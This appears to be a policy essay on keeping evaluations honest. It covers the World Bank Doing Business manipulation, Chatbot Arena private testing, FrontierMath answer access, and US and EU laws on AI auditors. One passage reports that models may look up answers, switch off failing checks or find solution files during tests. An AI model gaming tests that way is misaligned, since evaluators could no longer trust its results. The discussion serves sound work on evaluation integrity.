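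China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. From May 2017, Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then asking its shareholders for more capital and expected China to play a key role. It later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers at the firm, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

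In October 2017 the team's final figures put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. A team leader approved the report for printing on 16 October. The next day Kim's aides met the team's leaders and asked them to simulate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. On 18 October the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over the issue and rejected that option for political reasons. She asked the team to try counting only the better of China's two measured cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average. This didn't work because it would have raised other countries as well.

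The head of the research department suggested publishing the real numbers with an explanation. Instead, a few team leaders worked with Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and a founder of the report, to find data points they could change that were open to "reasonable question" and would cause the "least damage" elsewhere. They chose three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. One involved a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the team could justify raising China's score for it, and no other country had the same law, so no other score would change. The three changes added almost a point to China's score and returned it to 78th place in the report the Bank published on 31 October.

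A ban on late changes to the method would have blocked the first two ideas but not the one that worked. The team kept the published method but changed how it applied it to one country, on points where a different judgement was easy to defend.

### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

The draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A team member went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct. The team then moved Saudi Arabia past Jordan instead, by adding a point for Saudi Arabia's rules on debts and cutting its estimate of the time companies there needed to comply with a new sales tax.

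Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the report measured. Djankov had predicted in a speech there in January 2019 that this advice would improve the country's results. Machen and colleagues concluded that a senior staff member had probably wanted to reward an important client. They found no evidence that the president's office or the board took part.

Azerbaijan suffered the opposite treatment. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts who supplied data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but left three out on his orders. He also brought forward a change in how the report scored the protection of minority investors, after learning it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The country lost nearly two points and dropped off the list of top improvers. Djankov maintained that the new method was more accurate, and the Bank's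 managers later agreed that it was technically sound. But an evaluator who introduces a sound method at the moment it will hurt a particular party is still biased against that party.

### Why the staff went along

The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) describes an internal audit in which nine of the 15 team members interviewed said they had been pressured to manipulate data. Eight of the nine admitted doing so. None had reported it at the time, because they feared retaliation. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States if the Bank didn't renew them. According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov had told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. The staff came forward in June 2020, after he had left.

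The team already required three people to approve each set of data, but the software didn't enforce this, and eleven users could unlock approved data without alerting any manager or leaving an audit trail. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank, all without documented approval from management outside the team.

Nine of the 112 changes were the irregular ones that staff later reported, and five of those nine had passed all three reviews. The reviewers worked for the same managers as the people who made the changes, so three reviews gave little more protection than one.

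### A dispute over responsibility

The Bank corrected the figures in December 2020, but establishing who was responsible proved much harder. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that China returned to 85th in the 2018 edition, Saudi Arabia lost its place as top improver and Azerbaijan joined the top ten.

Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered anyone to alter data. Kim suggested that his aides might have misread his wish to know China's ranking as an instruction to improve it. The lawyers thought the aides had probably tried to produce the result they believed he wanted. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but emails and building entry records contradicted him.

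The lawyers also concluded that Georgieva had played a key role. Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 2019, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", Taiwan News reported. The IMF's board met eight times on the matter, concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (MercoPress, 2021), and reaffirmed its confidence in her. BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021) reported that the United States and Japan, the IMF's largest shareholders, had urged caution about reaffirming confidence in her. Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) noted that WilmerHale was also to report on possible misconduct by staff, but to the human resources department and not the board.

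The IMF board's decision concerned one person's conduct and didn't challenge the corrections. But two well-resourced inquiries reached different conclusions about her because the important instructions came in meetings and private conversations, and nobody had to record them. The Bank had also wiped employees' phones when they left or upgraded. A rule requiring staff to log every request to change a score, and who made it, would have settled much of the dispute.

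The World Bank ended its Doing Business report on 16 September 2021, the day it published the lawyers' findings (World Bank, 2021). The index also ended for countries whose scores had not been changed to favour or harm them.

### What the successor does differently

The replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), has no overall score, so governments no longer have a single ranking to compete over. It scores ten topics and three broader areas, and sorts countries into five equal groups on each, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A country near the boundary between two groups may still gain a good deal from a small change.

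The team normally consults three to five private experts for each questionnaire and uses the median answer, so one extreme answer has little effect. Governments can fill in the questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only as a check. Governments can also meet the team to ask about methods and data, but the World Bank doesn't allow changes to the data in these meetings. All the detailed data are public, along with tools for reproducing the results. The database keeps earlier versions and an audit trail. Some team members are responsible for ethics and compliance.

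These rules address most of what went wrong in 2017 and 2019, although the Bank still depends on the governments it scores. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which covers a sister project on regions and cities, allows a government to pay for its own assessment and help choose the topics and places. An AI developer with the same rights could have its strongest product tested on its best subjects, and the report could then mislead readers even though every score in it was accurate.

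### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A company can also distort a score without any help from the evaluator's staff. Chatbot Arena, which academics started in 2023, became the most influential public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. On the Arena's scale, a model with score *a* beats a model with score *b* with probability

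1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

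In a test of how much it could help to submit more than one entry, two identical copies of one model were submitted under different names. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce the gap between the identical copies. Submitting more than one entry helps because each gives the developer another chance at a high score.

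The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions. If the margins in their experiment were ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above the average. Scores would spread further apart if the versions really differed, but part of the top version's lead would then be genuine.

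Private versions also give a developer more of the prompts that visitors type, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This is good evidence that a model can learn the test without becoming much better in general.

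Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the paper discloses this. The operators, then known as LMArena, rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that a developer who submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public can't use. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a score private until release, but it doesn't justify omitting the number of attempts when the operators publish the winning score.

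Llama 4 also showed that the model on a leaderboard may not be the one people get. Meta's second-place entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released publicly came in around 32nd when the Arena's operators added it. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their policy. They also promised to change how often each model is shown to voters. Since then they have turned the Arena into a venture-backed company that sells evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a new reason to keep them happy.

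### The best of 27 attempts

Even an honest test gives slightly different results each time. Suppose that Company A makes N versions of its system, all with a true quality of 38, and that their scores vary around 38 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. The expected best score is

38 + 6 × d(N)

where d(N) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest of N random draws and the mean. For 27 draws d is almost exactly 2, so the best version scores about 12 points above the average, at 50. That is the pass mark.

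| Versions tested | Expected best score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 2% |
| 3 | 43 | 7% |
| 10 | 47 | 21% |
| 27 | 50 | 46% |

If a pass saves Company A $400 million, 27 attempts are worth about $176 million more to it than one. The 26 extra attempts cost $52 million at $2 million each, so the company can expect to gain from repeating the assessment without lying to anyone or improving anything.

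Publishing the latest score instead of the best one makes no difference, because the company can stop as soon as it passes. Testing the winning version again on new items works much better. If the versions are equally good, the winner's expected score on the second test is 38 again, and the chance of passing both tests is only about 1%. If half of the variance in scores came from real differences between versions, the winner would on average be 6 points better than the others and would score about 44 on the second test.

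An evaluator can use the same trick against a company. If it prompted a system with a true score of 62 in 27 different ways and published only the lowest result, the system would appear to score about 50. Evaluators do need to experiment with prompts, since a badly worded one can hide what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* therefore advises them to do this on one set of items, typically 70–80% of the total, and to keep the rest for a single final test. It calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

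### FrontierMath and access to the answers

Epoch AI, a research group, released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. It kept almost all of the benchmark's several hundred new problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

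Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this until around the time of the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Its leaders admitted that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

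No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with the problems and answers can also use them to choose between versions of a model, which creates the selection effect without any training. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems in December, and the released model was not the one tested then. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked them in December. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark. In 2026 it added a collection of unsolved research problems, which have no answer key to leak.

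### Rules against tuning to the test

The invented body's charter could require it to hold back test items that no assessed party or funder has seen, and to use them only for the official score. This makes the score less precise, because a held-out set is usually small. If a model can solve a quarter of all problems of a given kind, its score on 50 of them will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 2.5 points on 300. The body also has to write new items regularly, since each test reveals some items to the developer of the tested system. A company can't point out a faulty question it has never seen, so an outside reviewer should be able to inspect the items on the company's behalf.

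Held-out items don't stop a model from finding other shortcuts. The International Network warns that models may look up answers online, switch off checks they are failing or find solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of transcripts as well as count correct answers.

A limit on attempts deals with selection directly. Singh and colleagues propose that a developer should test no more than about three private versions at once, and that the Arena should permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. The invented body's charter might allow one official assessment of each system, and another only after the company has described a substantial change. The report would state the number of attempts and identify the exact version tested, so that the company couldn't release a different one under the same name.

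But a strict limit can be unfair. A company whose system deserves a 55 has a 20% chance of scoring below 50 on a single test with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the body runs three independent tests and publishes the average, that risk falls to about 7%, and Company A's chance of passing falls from 2% to well under 0.1%. Three tests at $2 million each cost $6 million, a lot for a body with a budget of $20 million but very little compared with what depends on the result. The body should choose the number of tests in advance and include all of them in the average.

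### Rules against pressure on scorers

The written plan that Kalkar and colleagues suggest should also fix the items, weights, scoring guide and pass mark before testing starts. The International Network recommends such preregistration, in which other people review and approve the plan before the evaluators begin work on the model. If publishing the plan would reveal held-out items, the body can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match the plan if anyone changed a word. A plan fixed in March may leave out a danger discovered in May. Evaluators should be free to investigate that danger and report what they find, but not to count their findings in the score.

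Blind scoring reduces unconscious bias and makes it harder for scorers under pressure to favour or punish a particular company. But scorers may still recognise a model by its style when the company's name is removed. Where an AI model does the marking, people should check a sample of its marks, also without knowing whose system produced the answers.

Two people who report to different superiors should approve each final score. Suppose pressure from a director would persuade any one reviewer half the time. If the second reviewer has nothing to fear from the same director, the chance that both give in falls to a quarter. If they share a boss, it may stay close to a half, as the reviews at the World Bank suggest. The invented body could give the second signature to an outside scientist on a fixed term whom the director can't dismiss. This adds a few days to each assessment and risks deadlock,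 but the report can give both scores if the two disagree.

The body should also keep a public log of every change to a method or score. Each entry would give the old and new values, the reason for the change, who requested it and who approved it. The log should also include requests that the body refused and those made by telephone or in conversation, because people who want a favour seldom ask in writing. Machen and colleagues stress that Chinese officials did nothing improper by raising concerns about their ranking. Company A likewise has a right to argue that the body has marked an answer wrongly, and the log would let it do so openly. Some entries must omit the wording of held-out items or a company's secrets until it is safe to publish them.

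Finally, the charter should require each assessment to use the version of the method in force when it began, and apply a new version only to assessments that start later. Azerbaijan would then have had its 2020 score under the old method and a year's notice of the new one. The charter should not ban all changes to the method while any result is pending, because some assessment is almost always in progress and the body could never change anything.

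The body should make an exception for outright mistakes. If an item has a wrong answer key, the body should correct or remove it for every system scored on it, whether this raises or lowers their scores. Removing it only for the company that complained would reward whoever can afford to check the most questions.

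## Lawsuits, state pressure and the licensing of evaluators

A charter binds only those who accept it. An evaluator's staff accept the charter's scoring rules when they take the job, and a company accepts its publication rules when it signs an access agreement, which can also include a promise not to sue over an honest finding. But METR tested three Chinese models without their developers' involvement, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't need a company's consent to grade it. A charter can't stop a company that hasn't signed an agreement from suing, or a government from withdrawing the evaluator's licence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to bring retaliatory lawsuits, but only a law can require a judge to dismiss them.

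### Suing over a bad review

A company can sue for product disparagement when someone publishes a false statement of fact about its product and the company loses money as a result. American law protects honest opinions, and a score is partly an opinion because somebody had to choose the tests and weights. In 2009 a federal judge treated a ranking by the research firm Gartner as opinion and dismissed a suit by a software company that objected to its place. But an AI evaluation also contains statements of fact, such as that a monitor missed seven of ten test attacks, and these can be false.

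The leading American case, *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), was about a loudspeaker review. In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, a magazine published by the non-profit Consumers Union, wrote that instruments heard through the Bose 901 tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, didn't believe the engineer who testified that this was what he had meant by the phrase, and ruled for Bose. An appeals court reversed the judgment, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three.

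The lower courts had required Bose to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The Supreme Court assumed this standard applied. It held that appeals judges must examine for themselves whether the evidence clearly proves malice, and that a poorly chosen phrase wasn't enough to prove it. The ruling is still good law and gives honest evaluators room for error. But Consumers Union didn't win until 14 years after the review appeared.

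In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because the small off-road car tipped onto two wheels in an emergency steering test. Suzuki sued in 1996, accusing Consumers Union of rigging the test. Drivers had completed dozens of runs on the usual course without tipping the car before the testers changed the course. Consumers Union maintained that the new course better imitated a real emergency. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it, holding that a jury could reasonably infer actual malice from the evidence. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

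The parties settled in July 2004, so no jury decided whether the test was rigged. Neither side paid the other. Consumers Union kept its rating but said it had not meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. The Ninth Circuit's ruling remains a precedent, and it gives AI evaluators a reason to set their plans before testing and log every change. If Consumers Union had recorded in advance when it would modify a course, Suzuki would have found it much harder to argue that the testers had kept going until they got the result they wanted.

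### Suing over how the evaluator got its data

A company can sue over an evaluator's methods instead of disputing the findings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, published reports on hate speech on the social network X. In July 2023 X sued it for breach of contract and unauthorised access to data, among other claims. X did not claim defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. It mainly complained that the group had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and that advertisers had left because of the reports. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars in damages.

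Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that X lost advertising because of what the group had published, not how it collected the posts, so X couldn't recover the money through a contract claim without meeting the standards for a claim about speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The case is closer to AI evaluation than the loudspeaker or car cases, because anyone who tests a model through an ordinary account has to accept the developer's terms. Those terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which many safety tests involve. Breyer's reasoning would protect an evaluator against a claim for lost sales, but it would help less if the company sued for a loss caused by the testing itself, such as the cost of repairing a system the evaluator had disrupted.

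### Subpoenas to critics

A company can also burden an organisation without suing it. In 2025, during litigation with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its safety index. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a demand for private messages, including some about a California AI safety bill. He refused to provide the documents about the bill.

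Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Asking who pays a critic is legitimate, but Kwon's explanation accounts for the demand for information about Musk's money much better than it accounts for the demand for messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, told NBC News that his group later had trouble getting insurance.

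### Early dismissal and safe harbours

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to silence criticism. Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws. Under California's, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, and the company suing must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the company usually pays the defendant's legal fees. Until the judge rules, the law normally suspends the exchange of documents, which is often the most expensive part of a case. Breyer applied this law to X's state-law claims.

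Suppose Company A could sue the hypothetical assessment body for five years at a cost of $10 million. With $400 million at stake, the suit is worth bringing if it has more than a 2.5% chance of getting the score withdrawn. An anti-SLAPP law might end the case within months and leave the company with costs of $1 million, including the assessment body's legal fees. The suit is then worth bringing if its chance of success is above 0.25%. Early dismissal makes a bad lawsuit cheaper for the company too, so in this example it deters the company only if it cuts the chance of success more than tenfold. It probably does, because an evaluator is much less likely to give in when it expects to win within months.

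State anti-SLAPP laws don't cover claims under federal law, such as the main American statute on computer hacking, and federal courts disagree about whether they must apply these laws at all. A company that operates in several states may be able to sue in the one with the weakest law. In the EU, a 2024 directive gave member states until May 2026 to provide for early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element.

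A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they follow set conditions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Such a promise covers only the companies that make it, and a company could revise its promise after an evaluator gives it a low score. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

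A statute would be firmer, and could protect any evaluator that takes no more data than it needs, keeps the data secure, warns the developer about exploitable vulnerabilities and publishes its methods. It should not protect deliberate falsehood, because Company A needs a remedy if an evaluator invents a result. The federal discussion draft that would shield IVOs from lawsuits is only a proposal, and neither of California's new laws on evaluators contains such a shield. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), in a version that never became law, would have protected the state, its technology agency and the members of an advisory council from lawsuits over licensing decisions, but would not have protected the evaluators they licensed from lawsuits over unpopular findings.

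### Paying for a defence

Even a winning defendant needs money until it wins. Media Matters, a non-profit that X sued in a separate case, had spent about $15 million on legal fees in 20 months, *The New York Times* reported in July 2025, on X's suits and related government investigations. At that rate, a defence fund of $10 million would last the invented body about 13 months. Its charter could combine several protections:

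- Indemnity: the body pays the legal costs and damages of assessors, board members and outside reviewers whom anyone sues over their work, unless a court finds that they lied or took a bribe. Without this, Company A could sue a single assessor and leave the body alone.
- Insurance: the body buys cover for several years at a time, before it publishes anything controversial.
- A defence fund: the body keeps $10 million apart from its ordinary reserve and can't spend it on salaries or tests.
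- Settlement: nobody may change a score to end a lawsuit. A score changes only if the evidence shows that it was wrong.

The rule on settlement can conflict with the body's insurance. Many insurers control the defence of a claim or can limit what they pay if the client refuses a reasonable settlement. An insurer facing a $10 million legal bill may well prefer that the body retract its findings. The body therefore needs a policy that leaves it in control of decisions about findings, and will probably have to pay more for it.

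A defence fund could also harm the assessed party by helping a careless evaluator defend a false finding for years. The charter could require an outside lawyer to review each claim within 60 days, and require the fund to stop paying to defend any statement the evaluator can no longer support.

### California's two laws

Governments can also protect or threaten evaluators through licensing. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he presented them as safeguards against dangers that recent incidents had shown, and urged the federal government to pass national rules.

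SB 813 creates a state designation for IVOs. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending designations. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the party it assesses.

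The assessed party may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. An IVO still has an incentive to please clients who might hire it again. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO.

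AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack a bank would often fall outside this definition, so much of what METR or SecureBio does may not require registration.

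Its rules on conflicts are stricter than AEF-1's in several ways. A registered auditor can't audit its own work, or take on an audit if it has a tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Individuals can't seek or discuss a job with the audited company during an audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at that company in the previous 12 months can't work on the audit.

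An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from accepting a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job at the company within days of signing the report. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow those of their own profession, which are strict about employment discussions and shareholdings.

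The report must describe any important gaps in access and anything within its scope that the auditor couldn't assess. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

An evaluator that fears losing its licence may avoid offending whoever can revoke it, so the rules for revocation matter as much as those for designation. AB 1405 lets the agency remove an auditor for breaking the law, but only after written notice of the reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. SB 813 leaves the procedure to the agency, which must consider matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, security lapses and conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the IVO. Company A could easily argue that a score of 38 showed poor objectivity. The agency can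 close this gap by adopting procedures that give IVOs the same right to notice and a reply, and that state that an unfavourable finding is never in itself a ground for suspension.

### Illinois, Virginia and New York

Illinois took the opposite approach to California. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) date the Act to 6 July 2026 in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act requires audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the Act.

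The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but no agency licenses it, and the developer chooses and pays it. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may require it to read sensitive material on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself, within whatever limits the attorney general enforces. The Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would not deter a company with $400 million at stake.

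Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors. California does license them, but developers don't have to hire one. A developer in both states could meet its Illinois duty by hiring a California-designated IVO, but it could also choose an auditor that no government has examined.

Virginia has done neither so far. The final version of HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs a legislative commission to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that the House passed its own version by 79 votes to 19. The Senate then substituted another, and the governor approved the final version on 8 April.

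The February version from a House committee, which did not become law, would have let the state's technology agency license evaluators that were independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. Members of its advisory council couldn't own shares in AI companies or take a job with an AI firm or an IVO for a year after leaving. The agency would have had to revoke a licence if a system the evaluator had verified later caused serious harm of the kind it had checked for, though it could first let the evaluator correct the problem.

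That last rule would make evaluators careful about granting a pass, but an evaluator could lose its licence only for wrongly passing a company, not for wrongly failing one. Since even a sound assessment can't rule out all harm, a cautious evaluator might fail any system it had doubts about. A fairer rule would revoke a licence for careless work, whichever party it hurt.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and register every two years. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to undergo an independent audit, so the act gives evaluators some publicity but no additional power.

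### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the job of evaluating models to a public authority, the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't avoid such an evaluation by hiring a different evaluator. It can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

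A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Commission and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk. The alert gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry that officials might prefer to avoid. Members must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of their interests. But the Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms, so an expert who wants to stay has a reason not to embarrass it.

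For some high-risk products, the Act also uses private certifiers, called notified bodies, which national authorities designate. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, which closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's rule on control. It must also carry liability insurance unless its state assumes the liability. The American state laws don't require this insurance.

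| Law | Who approves the evaluator | Whether developers must use one | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates IVOs | No | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois | Nobody; the developer chooses | Yes, every year | 1 January 2028 |
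| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | No | Study due 1 November 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission appoints its own experts | The Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's consent | August 2026 |

### The objection to low minimum standards

The software industry opposed SB 813 partly because it considered the standards for evaluators too low. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the bill's author on 25 August that SB 813 "provides few objective minimum qualifications". The bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independent validation of their methods. The association warned that a state designation could lend credibility to organisations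 of very uneven quality.

Legislators amended the bill again after this letter, but the final text still lists none of the four requirements. The objection is sound on this point, since a company that might score 38 has a right to a competent assessor. The agency can still write such requirements into its criteria before 2028. But the association, whose members would benefit if the scheme never began, also argued that creating any state scheme was premature and preferred companies' own impact assessments to third-party audits.

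High entry requirements can also cause capture. If California required ten years of experience in auditing AI, almost nobody would qualify except large accounting and consulting firms that could count older kinds of work, and many of those firms sell other services to AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues' proposals for designation cover conduct as well as credentials. Regular checks on an evaluator's results would reveal more about its competence than a list of past clients would. California could combine modest entry requirements with a test in which every applicant assesses the same system, where the agency has planted some faults.

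Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The association also worried that companies might feel forced to buy audits for legal protection, and pointed out that the bill doesn't explain who formally identifies a standard. For evaluators, the more important effect is that a favourable audit has financial value to a company being sued.

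### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

The benefit used to be much larger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave developers civil immunity for harm from systems that a private certifier had approved. Another draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) still summarizes, would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A more valuable certificate gives companies more reason to search for a certifier willing to grant it.

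Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, wants evaluators to compete. Its paper *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based standards, a "competitive marketplace" of licensed organisations verifies whether systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition can lower prices, encourage better methods and give a company an alternative if one evaluator is incompetent, but the evaluators' customers are the companies that want to pass.

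Suppose five designated evaluators would score Company A at 34, 36, 38, 43 and 51. Honest differences in method could explain all five scores. If an official draws one evaluator by lot, Company A has a 20% chance of passing, worth $80 million. If the company can find and hire the most lenient evaluator, it is certain to pass. The right to choose is then worth $320 million, although nobody has bribed anyone or lied. After a few years the lenient evaluator will have most of the customers, and the other four will have to relax their methods or look for other work.

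European medical device regulation shows that public designation of certifiers doesn't prevent lenient certification. Manufacturers could choose among dozens of publicly designated certifiers, called notified bodies. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented metal hip implant, modelled on one that its manufacturer had withdrawn, and found a notified body prepared to approve it. The sting didn't establish how common such leniency was. The EU later tightened its rules on notified bodies.

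No charter can solve evaluator shopping, because a strict evaluator has no power over companies that go elsewhere. If an outside body assigned evaluators, as the proposed federal clearinghouse would, companies could not choose their own. Where companies still choose, a law could make shopping visible. California's registry, which will list auditors, could also list each audit. Auditors would register each engagement before starting work and later record the result or why the work stopped. If Company A hired three evaluators and published only the score of 51, customers would see that two other assessments had ended without a public result.

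The agency could also repeat a random 20% of assessments, as in Gujarat, and investigate any evaluator whose scores differ from the repeats by more than chance would explain. It should investigate harsh evaluators as well as lenient ones, since an evaluator that always scores 10 points too low harms a good company as much as a lenient one harms the public. SB 813 already lets the agency consider failures to follow appropriate standards, so the agency might be able to start without a new law.

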